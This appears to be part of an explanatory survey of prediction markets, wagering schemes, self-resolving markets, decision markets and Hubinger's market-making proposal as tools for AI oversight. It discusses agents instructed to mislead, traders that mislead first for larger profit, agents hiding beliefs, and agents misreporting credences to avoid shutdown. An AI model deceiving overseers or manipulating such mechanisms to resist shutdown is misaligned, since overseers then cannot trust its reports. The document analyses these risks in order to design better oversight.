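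The paper also tested markets against debate, in which the agents exchange arguments, when some agents had instructions to mislead:

| Honest agents | Misleading agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Misleading agents did less damage when they had to pay to move the price, which is some evidence that markets are useful for oversight. A single honest agent would have beaten the market in every row, but it is difficult for an overseer to know which agent is honest.

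Comparisons like these need more questions than most studies use. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions, including debate and combining three independent answers. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two methods. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.02 in the Brier score takes about 350 questions per method. They didn't test a market among the agents, but a fair test of one would need to give every method the same model and information, as they did. It should also report how much computing each method uses, since their three-stage pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the three independent answers.

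Human markets have beaten averaged AI forecasts by a wide margin. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average of several models' forecasts on 208 Manifold questions had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than answering 50% every time, while the final market prices scored 0.098. Part of this gap exists because the final prices reflected later news, but the models' error was still twice that of market prices from August 2025, the latest date covered by any model's training data. Newer models do better, and Gu and colleagues found some that were more accurate than the market. Comparing human traders with AI averages doesn't show whether AI agents should trade with one another.

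A forecaster can also combine a market price with an AI forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this on two sets of questions. On heavily traded markets, the best mixture gave the AI forecast about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either source alone. On the other set, the mixture scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI forecast's 0.075 but better than the market's 0.097 (lower is better).

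### Wagers without trading

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, keep the bets but drop the trading. Each model submits a probability and a wager w, and the final forecast is the average of the probabilities, weighted by the wagers. Once the outcome is known, each model receives

w × (its score − the others' score − c·w)

where c is a positive constant and the score comes from a proper scoring rule. Without the last term, a risk-neutral model would wager either nothing or as much as it could, much like the traders in Manski's model. With it, a model that expects to beat the others by A does best by wagering A/(2c), so the wager shows how large an advantage the model expects.

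Under the Brier rule, an agent expects to beat the others' combined forecast by an amount proportional to the squared gap between that forecast and its own credence. An agent at 0.9 facing a combined forecast of 0.5 therefore wagers 16 times as much as an agent at 0.6. This would give overconfident agents far too much weight. In the experiments, though, a small network trained on past payouts set each model's wager, so a model could learn to wager less on the kinds of question it usually got wrong.

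Luo and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They report that their method matched the accuracy of centralised methods, some of which can read every model's internal state. The models' probabilities were taken directly from their output layers and did not change with the payments. The experiments therefore show that wagers can carry information about relative skill, but not that payment makes an AI agent honest.

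### Changes to the market's design

An operator can fix some of the problems that separate prices from beliefs, but every fix has a cost:

| Change | Problem it addresses | Cost | Use with AI agents so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets for every question | Rich agents dominate the price | The price no longer reflects past accuracy | Yes |
| Payment by scoring rule | Budgets and clumsy orders distort bets | Agents can't learn from one another's trades | In prompts, without real money |
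| Payment in chances of a prize | Risk-averse agents shade their reports | Payments depend more on luck | No known trial |
| A stated probability beside each trade | Bets don't match credences | More queries, and the stated number may be false | Partly, through private notes and saved forecasts |
| Limits on outside stakes | Agents hedge or manipulate | Requires access to the operator's accounts | No known trial |
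| Several model families | Copies make the same mistakes | Models may treat risk differently | Yes, in small experiments |

A market operator can give agents equal budgets and still take their records into account. The operator can reset every balance before each question, infer the agents' credences or ask for them, and then give more weight to agents with better past scores. This separates measuring what agents believe from deciding whom to trust.

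With a scoring rule, an agent's budget doesn't affect the measurement. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that the Brier penalty is twice the average loss from a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for every threshold between 0 and 1. Paying an agent by the Brier rule is therefore like offering it a tiny contract at every possible price, and the agent's report is the price at which it switches from buying to selling.

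The paper compares the probabilities that models report under a scoring rule with the points at which they switch choices in a series of separate decisions. These measures matched more closely for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 and a version of Qwen 3.6 that didn't reason before answering. This suggests that a capable model's stated probability can predict which simple bets it will take, as Smolin and Wilder also found.

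Paying AI agents for accuracy may not change what they report. When Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would determine their score, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed their answers about as much as they did when given the same prompt again. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed much more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 may already have been giving their best estimates, or the promised score may have given them no incentive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

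For each trade, the operator can ask several fresh copies of the agent that don't know about the trade for a probability. Answers vary between conversations, so the operator should average them. A large gap between the bet and the average would suggest a trading error, an outside stake or an unusual attitude to risk. However, an agent that deliberately hid its belief could make the two match.

An operator can reduce outside stakes by not telling agents about its investments or how it will use the price, but this does not reduce stakes that arose in training.

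Cautious agents may stay out of the market. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), researchers told some GPT-5.2 agents to have a low tolerance for risk. These agents put most or all of their money into other investments and rarely traded, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment. Excluding cautious agents was reasonable in a study of active traders, but in a market meant to measure a group's beliefs, it would leave out their credences.

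Mixing model families reduces shared errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, the correlation between agents' errors was 0.68 within a family and 0.40 between families. Ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters at the first correlation and 2.2 at the second. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. But a mixed group may contain both risk-neutral agents and Kelly bettors, and the price then depends on which agents hold which beliefs.

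### Paying in chances of a prize

Scoring rules assume that agents are risk-neutral. Suppose a log-utility agent has no other money and will receive £100 × (1 − squared error). If its credence is 0.70, it maximizes its expected utility by reporting about 0.62, because a less extreme report reduces the difference between its two possible payments.

The binarized scoring rule, which the economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed, removes this incentive by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a report of r wins the prize with probability

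1 − (r − y)²

An agent with a credence of 0.70 has a 79% chance of winning the prize if it reports 0.70 and a 75% chance if it reports 0.90. An agent receives either the prize or nothing, so any agent that wants the prize should maximise its chance of winning, however much it dislikes risk. Mantovani and Filippin paid people this way for their stated probabilities.

The rule doesn't remove the effect of outside stakes. An agent that would value the prize less after a shutdown would still understate its credence in a shutdown, just as it would when betting. The rule also can't motivate an agent that has no use for the prize.

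Using lottery tickets as a market's currency could make the price harder to interpret, because agents with fixed budgets of tickets should behave like the risk-neutral traders in Manski's model. Lottery tickets are therefore better suited to rewarding individual reports.

### AI safety via market making

Oversight is harder than forecasting because the overseer may not be able to check the answer. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can verify the report. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem because it needs the true outcome as an input.

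The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a method based on human judgement in *AI safety via market making* (2020). It trains two models on a yes-or-no question:

1. The market maker predicts the probability that a person will give the question after seeing all the arguments.
2. The trader writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.
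4. The person reads the arguments and gives a probability. Training rewards the market maker for having predicted it and the trader for moving the predictions.

The developer then discards the trader and uses the market maker to answer questions.

The comparison with a market is based on a trader who can influence the event it bets on. Suppose a Yes contract costs 0.60 and a No contract costs 0.40. An argument that would raise the person's probability of Yes to 0.90 gives Yes contracts an average return of 50%. An argument that would lower it to 0.30 gives No contracts an average return of 75%, so the trader prefers the second argument. A price that no argument can move estimates what the person would believe after hearing everything relevant.

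The market maker's price predicts what a person will conclude, and neither the market maker nor the trader has to believe that conclusion. If people find a false argument more convincing than any reply, the market maker will learn to predict the false conclusion. Hubinger accepts that the method shares this risk with debate. He suggests letting the trader question the earlier version of itself that wrote an argument, and inspect that version's internal workings, so that the trader can profit from exposing a lie.

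The trader must also care only about its current step. Suppose the prediction is 0.50, a misleading argument would lower it to 0.20, and the full evidence would raise it to 0.90. A trader that looks one step ahead presents the evidence, which moves the prediction by 0.40. A trader that plans further could mislead first and then present the evidence, for a total movement of 1.00. Hubinger thinks developers could detect planning across steps more easily than they could check how far ahead a planning model looks, and he considers this an advantage over debate. He also argues that market making accounts for every persuasive argument, whereas a debate covers only the two positions the debaters defend.

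A commenter on the proposal objected that it would overburden the human judge. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can give the sum of only two numbers. Two debaters can repeatedly halve the part of the list they disagree about and settle the question in about ten steps. Market making would need about a thousand, because the person has to reach the answer from the arguments alone. Hubinger replied that arguments could include the market maker's own answers for smaller sums. The person would then have to trust answers they couldn't check, although training that started with small sums might justify some of that trust.

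Experiments have tested only parts of this idea. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes showed that open models could play both roles, but didn't implement the training. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues also left out the training. They had one copy of a model give a probability and another argue against it, and repeated this up to ten times. The experiment involved no human participants or bets.

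They compared the final answer with the same model's first answer on five sets of questions:

| Model family | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | +6.1 to +10.0 |
| GPT | −1.0 to +2.7 |
| Llama 3 | −0.9 to +5.0 |

With market making, accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The baseline was a single answer, so the gains in other combinations may come from letting the model reason for longer. Gho and colleagues also report up to 8% higher accuracy than debate, but they didn't compare market making with averaging several answers from the same model, so their results don't show that it is a better use of the extra computing.

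### Markets for questions nobody can check

A self-resolving market pays traders without using the true outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a design in which agents report probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final report then replaces the outcome, so a Yes contract pays 0.80 if the last agent reports 0.80. The last few agents receive a flat fee.

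Suppose an agent moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70 in an LMSR market with b = 100, and the final report is 0.80. The agent has bought 84.7 Yes contracts for £51.1 that are now worth £67.8, a profit of £16.7.

Reporting honestly can be an agent's best strategy because the last agent knows more than the earlier ones. If everyone else reports honestly and reasons correctly, an honest agent should expect the final report to equal its own credence on average, because it can't predict whether later evidence will raise or lower the estimate.

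An agent may still want to exaggerate. In the example, its profit would rise to £29.4 if it could push the final report to 0.95. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that enough agents report afterwards for their evidence to outweigh the exaggeration. If every agent has an independent sensor that is right 80% of the time, their formula requires at least six later reports. A sponsor that wanted to score 20 agents on average and pay six a flat fee would close the market with probability 1/26 after each report.

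The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that agents are risk-neutral, reason perfectly and start from the same probabilities. It also assumes their evidence is independent given the truth, which copies of one AI model could easily violate. Suppose ten copies misread the same document and all assign a probability of 0.80 to a false claim. The first copy moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80, the others agree, and the first earns £19.3, whereas it would have lost £91.6 in an ordinary market.

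Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge other equilibria. All the agents could repeat the opening price and earn nothing from their reports, or they could all swap the meanings of Yes and No. Both seem unlikely among unrelated agents, but copies of a model might more easily settle on the same convention.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of self-resolving markets. It calls the name a misnomer because the design resembles peer prediction, in which agents earn money according to how their answers relate to one another's. It also considers ordinary markets that organisers settle at the final price, and argues that these would be bubbles because nothing would tie the price to the truth. Organisers once settled markets on scientific replications this way because the replications took too long. The prices had predicted 75% of replication results correctly,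 but the traders had expected a normal settlement, so this accuracy is little evidence of how well self-resolving markets would work.

The main argument for the design is that many oversight questions can't be settled in any better way. For example, if no one can verify whether an AI system's plan is safe, an ordinary market can't pay anyone for being right about it. Srinivasan and colleagues say the design still needs empirical tests.

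Researchers have tried related methods for training language models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models without known answers. Both methods can make honesty an equilibrium but can't identify a mistake that all the respondents share.

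*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market from evidence that the traders submit. This would give an overseer reasons as well as a price, such as the suspicious code in the backdoor example. The proposal would require deposits in some cases and use a language model to judge whether the evidence is genuine, so the overseer would have to trust that model instead of the traders.

### Decision markets

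A decision market estimates what would happen under each possible action, and the operator then takes the action with the best price. Such markets are appealing because decision-makers need to know how the results of their options compare. They can also pay an agent for showing that a popular plan is worse than the alternative.

The difficulty is that the operator observes the result of only one action. Suppose it must choose between two repairs, X and Y, for a faulty service. For each repair, it opens an LMSR market (with liquidity parameter b = 100) on whether the service will be working by midnight if the operator chooses that repair. It will choose the repair whose market has the higher price and cancel all trades in the other market.

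The last agent to trade sees prices of 0.40 for X and 0.80 for Y. Its credences are 0.70 for X and 0.80 for Y, so it agrees that Y is better but thinks X is underpriced. If it raises X to its true credence of 0.70, the operator chooses Y and cancels the trades on X, so the agent earns nothing. But if it also lowers Y to 0.69, the operator chooses X. The agent then expects to earn £18.4 on X, and it loses nothing on its false report about Y because the operator cancels that trade.

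In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If an operator always takes the action with the highest price, an agent can profit by exaggerating the chance that a worse action will succeed. Here the agent could leave Y's price unchanged, raise X's price to 0.81 and expect to earn £14.9. Othman and Sandholm also found a payment rule that gives a single expert a reason to recommend the best action, but it doesn't solve the problem for a market.

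Yiling Chen and co-authors showed that the operator can restore the incentive to trade honestly by choosing its action at random. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the operator must divide each profit or loss by the probability of the action it took. For example, the operator might take the higher-priced repair 90% of the time and the other 10%. A trade on the less likely repair then counts only one time in ten but for ten times as much, so its expected profit is the same as in an ordinary market.

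| How the operator chooses | Agent's final prices | Agent's expected profit | Chance that the repair works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher price | X 0.70, Y 0.80 (honest) | £0 | 80% |
| Always the higher price | X 0.70, Y 0.69 | £18.4 | 70% |
| Higher price 90% of the time | X 0.70, Y 0.80 (honest) | £18.4 | 79% |
| Higher price 90% of the time | X 0.70, Y 0.69 | £15.3 | 71% |

The false report about Y now costs the agent £3.1, but the operator has to choose the worse repair one time in ten, even after the market has identified the better one. Reducing that to one time in a hundred would increase the payments, raising the worst-case loss on an honest agent's trade on X from £693 to £6,931. A risk-averse agent might refuse such a bet, and an agent with a £1,000 budget couldn't cover the larger loss. An operator also couldn't credibly promise to take an action at random if that action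 might be catastrophic.

Prices may also fail to show what an action causes. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a health programme that governments adopt only when mortality is high. A market could correctly predict higher mortality with the programme than without it, even if the programme saves lives. This problem arises when the decision depends on information that traders don't yet have, so it is less of a concern for an operator that commits to choosing by price and a random draw.

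Demand is uncertain as well. According to Asterisk, the forecasting site Metaculus has explored questions of the form "if policy X happens, what will outcome Y be?", but the people who might use the answers haven't adopted them.

Randomisation makes honesty the best policy only for agents that don't care which action the operator takes. In the repair example, lying about Y raises the chance of X from 10% to 90% and costs the agent £3.1 in expectation. An agent that valued getting X at more than about £3.8 would still lie. If the choice were whether to shut down an AI agent, an overseer would need to know how much the agent cared about the result before trusting the price.
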